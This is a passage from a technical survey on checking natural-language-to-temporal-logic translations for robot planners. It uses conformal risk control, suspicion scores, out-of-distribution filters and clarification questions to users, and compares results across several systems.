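A rendering or a set of repeated translations can produce a suspicion score, but a planner needs a decision on whether to use the formula. If the formula is withheld, someone has to correct it or rephrase the instruction. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues presented SCP-NL2TL, which combines both signals into one score and uses labelled examples to set the threshold above which a formula is withheld. It needs only the instruction and the translator's formulas, so it can be added to any translator.

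### Two signals in one score

The first signal is a back-translation score. GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 compares this translation with the original instruction. GPT-5.4 awards up to 100 points each for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The score is calculated by dividing the average by 100 and subtracting the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 0. An invalid formula automatically scores 1, the worst possible score.

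In one example, the instruction was that if *p* then *q*, and "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The translator wrote G[3,12](p → q), with the interval on the outer operator, as in G[0,60](a → F d). The reference formula is G(p → G[3,12] q). The judge gave 95, 70, 40 and 68 points, an average of 68.25, so the back-translation score was 0.318 and the system withheld the formula. The label "wrong" is uncertain here, because "this scenario" could mean the whole "if … then" statement, which matches the translator's formula.

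The second signal is the disagreement score among five translations of the same instruction. SCP-NL2TL averages the two signals. If all five translations in the example had been equivalent, the disagreement score would have been zero and the combined score only 0.159. So when the translator repeats a mistake in all five translations, the combined score is only half the score from the rendering.

### Setting the threshold

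Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning scores into decisions with a known error rate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. It needs a calibration set, meaning past cases with known answers that were not used to train the model.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases, and each correct answer has a score for how poorly it fits the model's predictions. If a new case comes from the same source, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. A system that returns every answer scoring no higher than the 90th-lowest calibration score will therefore include the correct one at least 90 per cent of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*,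 stress that this holds for any way of scoring answers, even random noise. A bad way of scoring makes the set of answers too large to be useful.

The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Instructions drawn at random from one pool are exchangeable. If users start giving a different kind of instruction, the new ones are not exchangeable with the old.

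A planner usually needs one formula, so a set of possible formulas is of limited use. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that can limit other kinds of error, as long as the loss is bounded and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. In SCP-NL2TL, the loss is 1 if the system accepts a wrong formula and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold can only remove formulas from the accepted group, so it never increases the loss.

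Let *n* be the number of calibration cases, α the risk budget, and N(τ) the number of wrong calibration formulas with scores no higher than τ. The system uses the highest threshold τ for which

(N(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 calibration cases and a budget of 10 per cent, N(τ) + 1 can be at most 20.1, so at most 19 wrong formulas may score at or below the threshold. The extra 1 allows for the new formula, which might also be wrong.

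This works because the 200 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, so each of the 201 is equally likely to be the new one. Whichever case is new, the other 200 set the threshold, and a wrong formula can pass only if at most 20 wrong formulas in the whole group, including itself, score no higher than it does. At most 20 of the 201 cases can meet that condition, so the chance that the system accepts a wrong formula is at most 20 in 201, just under 10 per cent.

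The ten formulas from the earlier scoring example show what the rule does with very little data. The right ones scored 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60, and the wrong ones 0.10, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. With a 20 per cent budget, the system may accept one wrong formula, so the threshold is 0.50 and the system accepts five right formulas and one wrong one. With a 10 per cent budget, it may not accept any wrong formulas. Because one wrong formula and two right ones all scored 0.10, the system must reject all three. The threshold drops to 0.05, and the system accepts only one formula.

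The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data as well as the new case. An unlucky calibration set can therefore produce a threshold whose risk is above the budget.

### What a 10 per cent budget permits

The budget limits the joint risk, the share of all instructions whose formulas are both accepted and wrong. For a test on STL, Wang and colleagues pooled 600 calibration cases translated by GPT-5.2. With a 10 per cent budget, SCP-NL2TL accepted 34.7 per cent of formulas and withheld the rest. If the joint risk reached the full 10 per cent, about 29 per cent of the accepted formulas would be wrong, compared with about 47 per cent without any check.

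Part of the reason is that the rule accepts as many formulas as the budget allows. With a perfect score, which would rank every right formula below every wrong one, the system would accept all the right formulas, about 53 per cent of the total, and then add wrong ones until it reached the budget. It would then have accepted 63 per cent of the total, and about 16 per cent of those would be wrong. With a useless score, it would accept about 21 per cent. The actual figure, 34.7 per cent, is about a third of the way from useless to perfect.

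Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, explain when to use each kind of limit. A limit on joint risk suits someone who can tolerate a fixed amount of total harm. For example, a warehouse might be able to tolerate 100 faulty plans per 1,000 instructions. This limit allows most of the accepted formulas to be wrong, as long as the system accepts few enough of them. Someone who wants to trust each accepted formula needs a limit on the error among accepted formulas instead.

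That limit is harder to guarantee. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) attributes the difficulty to dividing by the number of accepted cases, which depends on the data, whereas joint risk always divides by the total number of cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to choose which cases to accept and another to set how many possible answers to return for each, so a planner is still left with several formulas. Bai and Jin's method fits translation better because it controls the average risk per accepted case across a batch and makes a yes-or-no decision about each case. SCP-NL2TL has no guarantee of this kind.

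### How well the signals separate right from wrong

Wang and colleagues compared the combined score with each of its parts and with two simpler alternatives. One is a direct judge, which skips the rendering. The other uses embeddings to measure how close the rendering is to the instruction. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The table gives the AUROC of each method, which is the chance that a wrong formula looks more suspicious than a right one.

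| Signal | STL | LTL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.867 |
| Back-translation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.871 |
| Direct judge | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.892 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.662 |
| Disagreement and back-translation combined | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.920 |

SpaTiaL is a logic related to STL that also describes spatial relations, such as one object being inside a region. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote the SpaTiaL formulas and was wrong about 15 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 wrote the STL and LTL formulas, so the columns differ in translator as well as in logic.

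The two signals work better together because they miss different errors. Disagreement cannot flag the 37.5 per cent of agreeing STL cases that were wrong. Back-translation caught some errors in the agreeing cases, but its AUROC of 0.600 there was not much better than chance.

These results are much weaker than those of Ye and Yin, whose panel of judges agreed with experts on 99.5 per cent of labelled formulas. The benchmarks may explain much of the difference. Experts labelled Ye and Yin's formulas by meaning, whereas Wang and colleagues count any departure from the reference formula as an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score often cannot detect errors of convention or resolve ambiguous instructions.

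A good ranking is not enough if many formulas have the same score. With five translations, the disagreement score can take only five values, and the lowest, 0, means all five agree. In the pooled STL data, the smallest budget under which a check based on disagreement alone could accept anything was 26.96 per cent, so with a 10 per cent budget it has to withhold everything. By the rule above, a minimum of 26.96 per cent means that 161 of the 600 calibration formulas were wrong although all five translations agreed, which is more than half of all the wrong formulas.

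Back-translation produces finer scores and accepted 28.0 per cent of the STL formulas, although its AUROC was slightly lower than disagreement's. The combined score could work with budgets as low as 4.8 per cent, but 28 wrong formulas had the lowest combined score in the calibration set, so no threshold could exclude them without withholding every formula.

### Structural errors in short instructions

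The combined score does worst where nearly all the errors are structural. Wang and colleagues divided the LTL instructions into three tiers by the number of propositions in the reference formula.

| Propositions | Disagreement | Back-translation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 2 | 0.556 | 0.558 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.616 | 0.731 | 0.752 |
| 4 or more | 0.646 | 0.803 | 0.812 |

In the shortest tier, 52.9 per cent of the errors were confused operators and 41.9 per cent were wrong scope or nesting. The propositions were almost always right. Wang and colleagues suggest that both signals perform poorly because a few operators can look plausible in either arrangement.

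They attribute the better results on longer instructions to a wider mix of errors. Mistakes with connectives, such as "and" for "if … then", made up 25 per cent of the errors in the longest tier. These errors are also structural, so the improvement does not mean that the check catches only mistakes about facts. A wrong connective may be easier to notice in English than a misplaced G.

One of the accepted STL translations supports this explanation. The instruction began with "If", the correct formula began with G, and the rendering began with "At all times, if". The judge gave 95 points for logical structure and 92 for temporal operators. A judge that takes off so little for an added "at all times" would probably take off little for a missing one. In an accepted LTL example, another instruction that begins with "if" has the formula F p → G ¬q, with no G around the whole formula. A short instruction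 may contain little else for the translator to get wrong, so the choice of whether to add this G can decide whether its formula counts as correct.

The scoring is also less informative for LTL than it appears. LTL has no time intervals, and the judge is told to award 100 points for time constraints when neither text states any. One of the four marks is therefore usually 100, so the back-translation score has less room to vary and disagreement has more influence on the average.

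### When the system withholds everything

The next table shows the joint risk of SCP-NL2TL with GPT-5.2 as the translator, averaged over 100 random divisions of the data. Each division has 200 calibration cases and 150 test cases per tier.

| Logic and propositions | Wrong without a check | 5% budget | 10% budget | 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL, at most 2 | 42.3% | withholds all | 6.9% | 19.0% |
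| STL, 3 | 43.4% | 4.6% | 9.7% | 19.2% |
| STL, 4 or more | 55.1% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 18.4% |
| LTL, at most 2 | 64.9% | withholds all | withholds all | 18.6% |
| LTL, 3 | 50.3% | withholds all | 7.7% | 19.0% |
| LTL, 4 or more | 50.3% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |

The system also withheld every formula for the shortest LTL instructions at a 15 per cent budget, which is safe but leaves the robot idle. Of the 200 calibration formulas in that tier, 36 were wrong but had the lowest score, so the smallest workable budget was 18.4 per cent. The operator can find this minimum from the calibration data before the robot starts work.

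Dividing the instructions into tiers affects the result. When Wang and colleagues pooled all the LTL cases, no formula could be accepted within a 10 per cent budget using any score, although some could be in the longer tiers when those were treated separately. An instruction's tier depends on the reference formula. A deployed system does not have that formula, so it would need to estimate the tier from the instruction or the translation.

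Withholding every formula can still be better than accepting many wrong ones. Wang and colleagues also tried the ordinary conformal rule, which controls how often a system keeps the right answer rather than how often it accepts a wrong one. At a nominal error rate of 10 per cent, the rule accepted an average of 84.8 wrong formulas for every 150 of the shortest LTL instructions.

GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, as OpenAI has since released newer ones, including the two in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The same rule would accept more formulas from a translator that made fewer errors. On SpaTiaL, where the fine-tuned translator was wrong less often, the system accepted 88.9 per cent of formulas at a 10 per cent budget, so at most about 11 per cent of the accepted formulas were wrong.

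A 10 per cent budget is also too loose for a better translator. On the easiest SpaTiaL tier, only 3.7 per cent of formulas were wrong before any check, so the check could accept every formula and stay within budget. Improving on such a translator requires a much smaller budget, and therefore more data. With 200 calibration cases, the smallest possible budget is 1 in 201, about 0.5 per cent. A budget of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 instructions with reliable reference formulas, and none of the wrong translations among them may score below the threshold.

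### Requiring several translations at once

A planner can use a set of candidate formulas by satisfying all of them. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) applies conformal risk control in this way to a simulated vehicle that moves between coloured regions. DeepSeek V4 Pro translates each requirement ten times. The system groups equivalent formulas, ranks the groups by size and joins one formula from each of the top *k* groups with "and", where calibration sets *k*. The system abstains if it cannot compute a vehicle strategy that satisfies the combined formula.

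Bayat and Jungers count a combined formula as safe if every trace that satisfies it also satisfies the reference, so it may be stricter than the reference but not more permissive. For the five earlier translations of pair E, a majority vote chose the wrong formula. Joining the formulas from both groups with "and" gives a formula equivalent to the right one, because the right formula implies the wrong one. In the same way, a single correct translation can correct any number of translations that are too permissive.

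Errors that make a formula too strict remain. Joining the right and wrong formulas of pair B with "and" gives the wrong one, G(a ∧ F d). This counts as safe because it allows nothing that the right formula forbids, but the planner may still find no plan or keep a siren sounding.

The researchers calibrated the system on 300 specifications and tested it on 826 others.

| Risk budget | Joint risk in the test | Requirements that got a strategy |
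|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 13.49% | 84.55% |
| 20% | 16.40% | 86.33% |
| 25% | 22.89% | 89.54% |
| One translation, no budget | 22.68% | 88.54% |

With a 15 per cent budget, the system combined up to three groups and reduced the joint risk by about 9 percentage points, while the rate at which it issued strategies fell by only 4 points. About 16 per cent of the strategies it issued came from formulas that were too permissive. Not all of these strategies would make the vehicle break the instruction, because a strategy can happen to avoid the behaviour that the formula wrongly allows. Bayat and Jungers state that their guarantee, like that of SCP-NL2TL, limits the joint risk and not the error among issued strategies.

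At 10 per cent, the system withheld everything because even joining all the groups left too much risk. When it did join them all, 99.45 per cent of the combined formulas were satisfiable, but only 82.22 per cent were both satisfiable and safe. So for about 17 per cent of the requirements, every usable translation accepted some trace that the reference rejects. This is direct evidence that repeated translations share permissive mistakes, which no choice of *k* can remove.

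### Screening out unusual instructions

The threshold's guarantee depends on exchangeability, so SCP-NL2TL has a filter meant to stop unfamiliar instructions before translation. The filter embeds each instruction, measures its average distance from the nearest instructions in a reference set, and compares that distance with those of 50 other familiar instructions. If at most one of the 50 is at least as far from the reference set, the filter rejects the new instruction. An instruction from the same source as the 50 has at most a 2 in 51 chance, about 4 per cent, of being rejected.

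Wang and colleagues tested the filter by calibrating the system on one STL tier and giving it instructions from another. They borrowed this test from *SConU* (2025), a method for language models that excludes questions on which the model's uncertainty is unlike that on the calibration set. In the table, short means at most two propositions, medium means three, and long means four or more. The risk budget was 10 per cent.

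| Calibrated on | Tested on | Joint risk without filter | Joint risk with filter | Withheld by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| Short | Medium | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Short | Long | 8.3% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Medium | Short | 10.9% | 2.6% | 39.5% |
| Medium | Medium | 12.5% | 11.0% | 5.4% |
| Medium | Long | 12.3% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| Long | Short | 10.9% | 2.6% | 32.1% |
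| Long | Medium | 15.1% | 15.1% | 2.6% |
| Long | Long | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0.7% |

The filter lowered the risk in five of the six rows where the tiers differ. It had no effect on the risk in the other row, which pairs medium instructions with a system calibrated on long ones. Five of the six rows ended within the budget, including two that were already within it before filtering.

The table gives a less favourable picture than the paper's text, which says that every change of tier raises the risk and that only four rows end within budget. More puzzling, two of the three rows with no change of tier are over budget even with the filter, although the guarantee should cover them. The researchers kept the thresholds fixed in this test, which may explain the overruns, because a fixed threshold from an unlucky calibration set can lead to a risk above the budget. The change of tier itself did little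 harm, since the risk was higher than in the matching row without a change in only three of the six cases.

The threshold alone would have rejected some of the formulas that the filter withheld. In the four rows where the filter had the most effect, it stopped between 5.2 and 15.6 per cent of all inputs that the threshold would have accepted. Between 39 and 72 per cent of those formulas were wrong, so the filter also withheld many correct ones.

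### New combinations of operators

The tiers are defined by the number of propositions, so this experiment does not test novel compositions. Wang and colleagues did not test on any arrangement of operators that they had withheld from the calibration set.

The filter may not detect such an arrangement. If the reference set has "whenever", "then" and "until" instructions about the same robot and house, the embedding of pair E's instruction could be close to several of theirs.

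*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) gives some reason for this concern. It examines systems that approve a text if its embedding is close enough to another text's. Changes such as adding a "not" or reversing scope keep most of the words. In the natural examples, texts with reversed meanings shared about 72 per cent of their distinct words with the original, while faithful restatements shared about 6 per cent. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons. When the researchers balanced the overlap in wording, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings reflect some changes of meaning, but shared words can outweigh them.

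*Sentence Smith* (2025) also found that embedding models often miss negation, and that swapped roles, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", accounted for about 21 per cent of their confusions. The model that SCP-NL2TL uses, all-mpnet-base-v2, was among the more robust. But when Wang and colleagues used embeddings to compare renderings with the shortest LTL instructions, the AUROC was 0.480, slightly worse than chance. This task differs from spotting unusual instructions, but the result shows how poorly embeddings can capture the arrangement of operators.

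A filter could examine structure instead. *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022) studies models that translate English into programs. It predicts failures on new combinations by checking whether small pieces of the correct program's structure were missing from the training data. Across five datasets, this rule had an AUROC between 0.784 and 0.933. However, a robot has only the translator's formula, not the correct one, and the translator's formula may be misleading. If the translator falls back on a familiar combination when given a new one, its formula will contain only familiar pieces.

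Instructions that get past the filter can make the joint risk exceed the budget. Barber, Candès and colleagues note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022) that deployed models often face data that are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Suppose 5 in every 100 instructions are combinations absent from the calibration set, and the translator writes a wrong formula for each, with a score low enough to pass the filter. If the joint risk for the other 95 is 10 per cent, the overall risk is 14.5 per cent. That is only 4.5 percentage points higher, even though every new combination leads to a wrong plan.

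Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to correct for a known change in the mix of cases by giving more weight to calibration cases that have become more common. This correction cannot help with a combination missing from the calibration set, because there is no case to reweight.

Researchers could instead include such combinations in the calibration set from the start. They could leave some templates out of the translator's training data and prompt, as Liu and colleagues did, and calibrate on instructions based on those templates. The threshold would then reflect how often the translator gets unfamiliar structures wrong while the suspicion score stays low. The guarantee would cover new combinations only if users produced them in about the same proportions as in the calibration set and with similar structures. If mistranslations of these combinations often had the lowest scores, a strict budget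 would again make the system withhold every formula.

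## Asking the user a question before acting

If a system withholds a doubtful formula, the robot sits idle until somebody steps in. Often the user could resolve the doubt in a few seconds. In pair D, the instruction was "Stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry." If the system can't choose between ¬k U y and ¬k W y, it can ask, "Does the floor have to dry at some point, or should I just stay out while it is wet?" If the user says that the floor need not dry, the system keeps the formula with W.

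The user's answer can select a finished formula, supply the next symbol of a half-written one, or add a missing detail to the instruction. In the last case, the translator then translates the revised instruction.

### Ambiguous instructions and mistranslated ones

In pair D, the user knows something that the instruction doesn't specify. Pair E's instruction, "Whenever the alarm sounds, visit the charger and then the dock, staying out of the kitchen until you have done both", has only one reasonable reading, and the translator got it wrong. Asking "May I cross the kitchen before I have been to the charger?" would expose the mistake, but the user has already answered that question in the instruction and may wonder why the robot is asking.

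Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, separate these two situations. They call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet every stated requirement but are not what the user wants. That depends on the task and the user, whereas a model's uncertainty shows in how much its answers vary. Answers can vary on a clear task because the task is too hard for the model. A model can also settle on one reading of an ambiguous sentence and return it every time. If disagreement among translations is the trigger for a question, there are four cases:

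| | Translations disagree | Translations agree |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | The system asks which reading the user wants | The robot follows the translator's preferred reading without asking |
| Clear instruction | The system asks something the user has already said, and the answer exposes the mistranslation | The robot acts on the formula, right or wrong, without asking |

A trigger can instead use the instruction's grammar. A robot could ask the user to choose whenever the parser from *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* leaves more than one formula, even if a language model would have returned the same one every time. The method looks for phrases that could attach to different parts of the sentence, so it would probably miss pair D, where the doubt is about the meaning of "until". It would also not prompt a question about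 pair E.

### KnowNo and DidYouMean

According to *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), research on robots that ask questions first examined whether they could ask at all, then what they should ask, and later when a question is justified. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an early parser for navigation and delivery commands that asked the user a question whenever it produced conflicting meanings for a command.

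*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person a question. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and calibration sets the minimum probability an option needs to stay in the prediction set. The robot carries out the option if only one remains, and asks a person if several do. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which bowl if there is a metal one and a plastic one on the counter.

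In one test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted toy food by preferences it only partly knew. The target success rate was 75 per cent, and the arm completed 74 per cent of tasks with help and 38 per cent without it. But it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly.

In *Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2023) studied people who could answer incorrectly. Their model turned requests to a digital assistant into short programs. They wanted to stop wrong programs before they ran, which they call safety, without making the assistant refuse so often that it became unusable. For 100 programs in which the model had little confidence, they compared running them all, applying a confidence threshold, and showing people an English paraphrase of each program to accept or reject. In a fourth variant,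 the model translated each accepted paraphrase into a new program. Three people judged each paraphrase, and the majority vote determined whether it was accepted.

| Policy | Programs run | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Confidence threshold | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Ask for confirmation | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| Ask, then translate the paraphrase | 68 | 40 | 28 |

The threshold stopped 51 of the 67 wrong programs, but also about half of the right ones. Asking for confirmation kept nearly all the right programs, but people also accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of 55 per cent. Ye and Yin's study of people checking temporal-logic formulas reports no comparable figure. The rate may not carry over, because a trained model wrote the paraphrases and sometimes left out the detail that made a program wrong.

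### Building a formula one symbol at a time

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, applied KnowNo's approach to translation into LTL. Two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, build the formula from left to right:

1. The program gives GPT-4o the instruction, a list of the robot's skills and the formula so far, and requests the next symbol. This can be an operator, a bracket, a proposition or a mark that ends the formula.
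2. It repeats the request ten times, discards malformed answers and merges propositions that mean nearly the same, such as "car" and "vehicle". The share of answers that give a symbol serves as the model's confidence in it.
3. Every symbol whose share reaches a threshold goes into the prediction set. If the set has one member, the program adds it to the formula and moves on.
4. If the set has several members, DeepSeek-V3 answers the same question ten times, and the program keeps only the symbols that are in both models' sets. If one remains, the program adds it.
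5. If several remain, the user picks one. If none remains, or the right symbol is missing, the translation stops and counts as a failure.

In pair A, suppose the formula so far is G, the threshold is 0.3, and six of GPT-4o's ten answers are an opening bracket, which leads towards G(a → F d). The other four are *a*, which leads towards G a → F d, which means (G a) → F d. Both symbols pass the threshold. If nine of DeepSeek-V3's answers are the bracket, the program adds it without asking the user. If DeepSeek-V3 is also split, the user must choose between a bracket and "the alarm is sounding".

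To set the threshold, the researchers use calibration instructions with known formulas. They supply the correct symbols one at a time and record the lowest share that either model gives the correct symbol at any step. An instruction's score is 1 minus that share. The worst step determines the score, so the guarantee covers the whole formula. At a target of 95 per cent, at least 95 per cent of new instructions should end with a formula equivalent to the correct one.

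The guarantee assumes that new instructions come from the same source as the calibration instructions, and that the user picks the right symbol whenever it is among the options. Always picking correctly is a lot to expect of a non-expert, since choosing between a bracket and a proposition requires knowing how each would affect the rest of the formula. Even the LTL students in *Little Tricky Logic* struggled to write formulas.

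Sundarsingh and colleagues also chose which formula counts as correct. One instruction in their dataset is to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while" delivering an item from a house to an office. "While" could mean that the two tasks are independent, or that the delivery starts after the robot reaches the street. They chose the first reading and count the second as an error. They note that the success rate may fall if a robot's user reads such sentences differently from the person who calibrated it.

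The dataset has 1,000 instructions for delivery and transport. Of these, 365 have at most two propositions, 440 have three or four, and 195 have five or more. In each of ten rounds, the researchers drew 200 instructions for calibration and 20 for testing.

| Target | Second model | Correct formulas | Steps with a user question | Instructions with a user question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | 94.44% | 0% | 0% |
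| 97% | Yes | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% |
| 99% | Yes | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% |
| 95% | No | 95.33% | 3.41% | 30% |
| 97% | No | 97% | 4.03% | 36% |
| 99% | No | 98.2% | 7.43% | 36.5% |

The success rates are close to the targets. When GPT-4o used its most common answer at every step, it got 87.4 per cent of a similar sample right. With DeepSeek-V3 as the second model and a 95 per cent target, the user answered no questions, so the second model accounts for the improvement. Taking more samples per step also reduces the number of questions. Without the second model, cutting the answers per step from ten to five raised the share of instructions that led to a question at the 95 per cent target from 30 to 58 per cent.

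### Confident mistakes

Suppose in pair A, all ten of GPT-4o's answers after G are *a*. The prediction set has one member, so the program writes G a without consulting DeepSeek-V3 or asking the user. The prompt then contains the wrong beginning, and G a → F d is a natural way to finish it. In their proof, Sundarsingh and colleagues count such cases among the failures the target allows.

Calibration can only respond to confident mistakes by making the prediction sets larger. With 200 calibration instructions and a 99 per cent target, the threshold depends on the second-highest score. If two instructions each have a step where one of the models never gives the right symbol, both score 1 and the threshold falls to zero. The prediction sets would then include every possible symbol, which would not help the user.

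Most of the models' mistakes were misplaced brackets. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o wrote F(m ∧ photo) ∧ G m, where *m* means that the robot is at the monument. This requires the robot to be there from the first moment. The correct formula, F(m ∧ photo ∧ G m), lets it travel there first. Sundarsingh and colleagues suggest a notation that puts operators first and needs no brackets. That would prevent unmatched brackets, but the model would still have to choose each operator's scope. In pair A, it would choose between starting with G and starting with the arrow.

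The researchers also calibrated the system on delivery tasks and tested it on 200 instructions about communication, conversation with people, and exploration.

| Target | Correct on new kinds of task | Instructions with a user question |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 84.5% | 6% |

At the 99 per cent target, the failure rate rose from 0.76 per cent on familiar tasks to 15.5 per cent on unfamiliar ones, while the share of instructions that led to a question rose only from 4 to 6 per cent. Failures include both wrong formulas and translations that stopped, so wrong formulas may have reached a planner in fewer than 15.5 per cent of cases. The test also changed the robot's skills and vocabulary, so it didn't isolate the effect of new arrangements of operators. But it shows that a system can become much less reliable without asking many more questions.

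### Finding missing information before translation

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines the English requirement before anyone relies on a formula. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model first looks for vagueness (a missing time, a missing number or an incomplete condition). If it finds any, GPT-4o asks the user for the missing detail and rewrites the requirement with the answer. The Llama model then checks the new version.

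A second detector looks for ambiguity, such as an "it" that could refer to two signals. If it finds any, GPT-4o writes several candidate STL formulas, translates them back into English and compares the descriptions. GPT-4o then asks the user only about the differences. When neither detector finds a problem, a model translates the final requirement into STL.

In the main example, the requirement is that between 10 and 150 seconds, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, signal x₂ "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". The first question is by how much, and the user answers 0.5. The second is when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The system then produces this formula:

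F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

Both answers were clear, but the formula is wrong as printed. G[0,30] is outside the scope of F, so it constrains x₂ only during the first 30 seconds of the run, even if x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100. The formula also represents a decrease of 0.5 as a value below 0.5. The questions resolved the doubts about the instruction, but the translator then made a structural error that the questions could not reveal, because none are asked after the final translation.

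On two benchmarks, ClarifySTL scored 67.12 and 70.74 per cent for formula accuracy, compared with 52.81 and 57.24 for the best earlier system. The abstract gives slightly smaller gains than the results table. Formula accuracy counts matching symbols, so a formula with one wrong operator among ten symbols can score 90 per cent. On sample signals, ClarifySTL's formulas gave the same result as the reference formula in 82.7 and 84.9 per cent of cases, about 12 points more than the earlier system's.

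Ten people with at least three years' experience of STL answered the questions. Experts judged 91.5 to 98.4 per cent of the formulas for defective requirements to be correct, depending on the type of defect and the benchmark. The participants hadn't written the requirements themselves, and when two of them clarified the same one, their answers led to matching formulas 87.2 per cent of the time.

The detectors were correct about 91 per cent of the time on vagueness and 93 per cent on ambiguity, while three computer science students scored 79 and 72 per cent. Most of the defects in this test came from GPT-4o, which had rewritten clear requirements to be vague or ambiguous. The detectors were trained on the same kind of text, so they may do worse on sentences that people write.

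ClarifySTL rarely asks users about clear requirements. Fang and colleagues tested the part that writes ambiguity questions on 50 of them with each of five models, and only three of the 250 attempts led to a question. This spares users needless questions, but it also means that a clear instruction like the one in pair E would probably go straight to the translator. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the candidate formulas are sometimes mistaken for ambiguity and lead to a question. Such a question can help by accident, but only if the ambiguity detector has already flagged the sentence and the candidates don't all contain the same error.

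### What a question costs

ClarifySTL needed an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement. When the researchers replaced its question-writing methods with a simple prompt, the average rose to 6 or more and accuracy fell. A poorly chosen question wastes the user's time and can lead to a worse formula.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how often the translator is wrong and how often the user notices. In the "Did You Mean...?" study, users caught 45 per cent of wrong formulas. At that rate, a robot that always asks would catch one error for roughly every five questions if it used GPT-5.2, which got 48 per cent of formulas wrong in Wang and colleagues' tests. With their fine-tuned translator, which got about 2 per cent wrong, the robot would catch one error for about every 110 questions.

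*As You Wish*, a paper by Zuzuárregui and Carpin for the 2026 ICRA robotics conference, replaces the user with a second model to avoid such "tedious requests for confirmation." In their system for planning farm robot missions, Claude Sonnet 4 writes a mission plan and, separately, an LTL formula for the same request. The Spot toolset generates runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they fit the request. If GPT-5 rejects them, Claude rewrites the formula. Otherwise, a program called SPIN checks the plan against the formula.

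In 63 of 70 attempts at 14 missions, the models agreed, and the plan passed SPIN's check and did what the user wanted. The weakest results were on two missions in vague, everyday wording, which each succeeded in two of five attempts. The system excludes the operator G, so it can't express standing rules like those in pairs A and E. GPT-5 receives only runs that satisfy the formula, so it can't detect behaviour that the formula wrongly forbids.

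A model standing in for the user can catch some mistranslations, but it has to guess what an ambiguous request means. A request to take "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other" could mean two readings between the trees, two readings of each tree, or one of each. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation and Claude chose another, but only the person who made the request could know which was right. Another user, a farmer, asked the robot to plant a 300-foot row in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. A correct formula for that order would send the robot out of the field, so asking the farmer is justified even though the instruction is clear.

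A robot can also ask fewer questions by remembering the answers. *PARAssist* describes an earlier system that filled in users' preferences from past conversations. A robot that has learned that its owner's "until" doesn't require the floor to dry could use the weak until operator, W, the next time. It would need to avoid applying that reading to every "until", since the same person may say "keep calling until someone answers" and expect someone to answer.

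### Choosing the most useful question

Kobalczyk and colleagues choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. Their program collects a sample of possible solutions, works out how each would answer a candidate question, and groups the solutions by answer. If group *k* contains a share *p*ₖ of the solutions, the expected information from the question, in bits, is

−Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Suppose a translator has produced eight different, equally likely formulas. A yes-or-no question that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single formula from the other seven gives only 0.54 bits. Asking the user to pick one of the eight gives 3 bits, but the user has to study all eight formulas. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore recommend questions with few possible answers and an even split. Their rule also subtracts a penalty for each question, although they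 treated this penalty as constant in their experiments.

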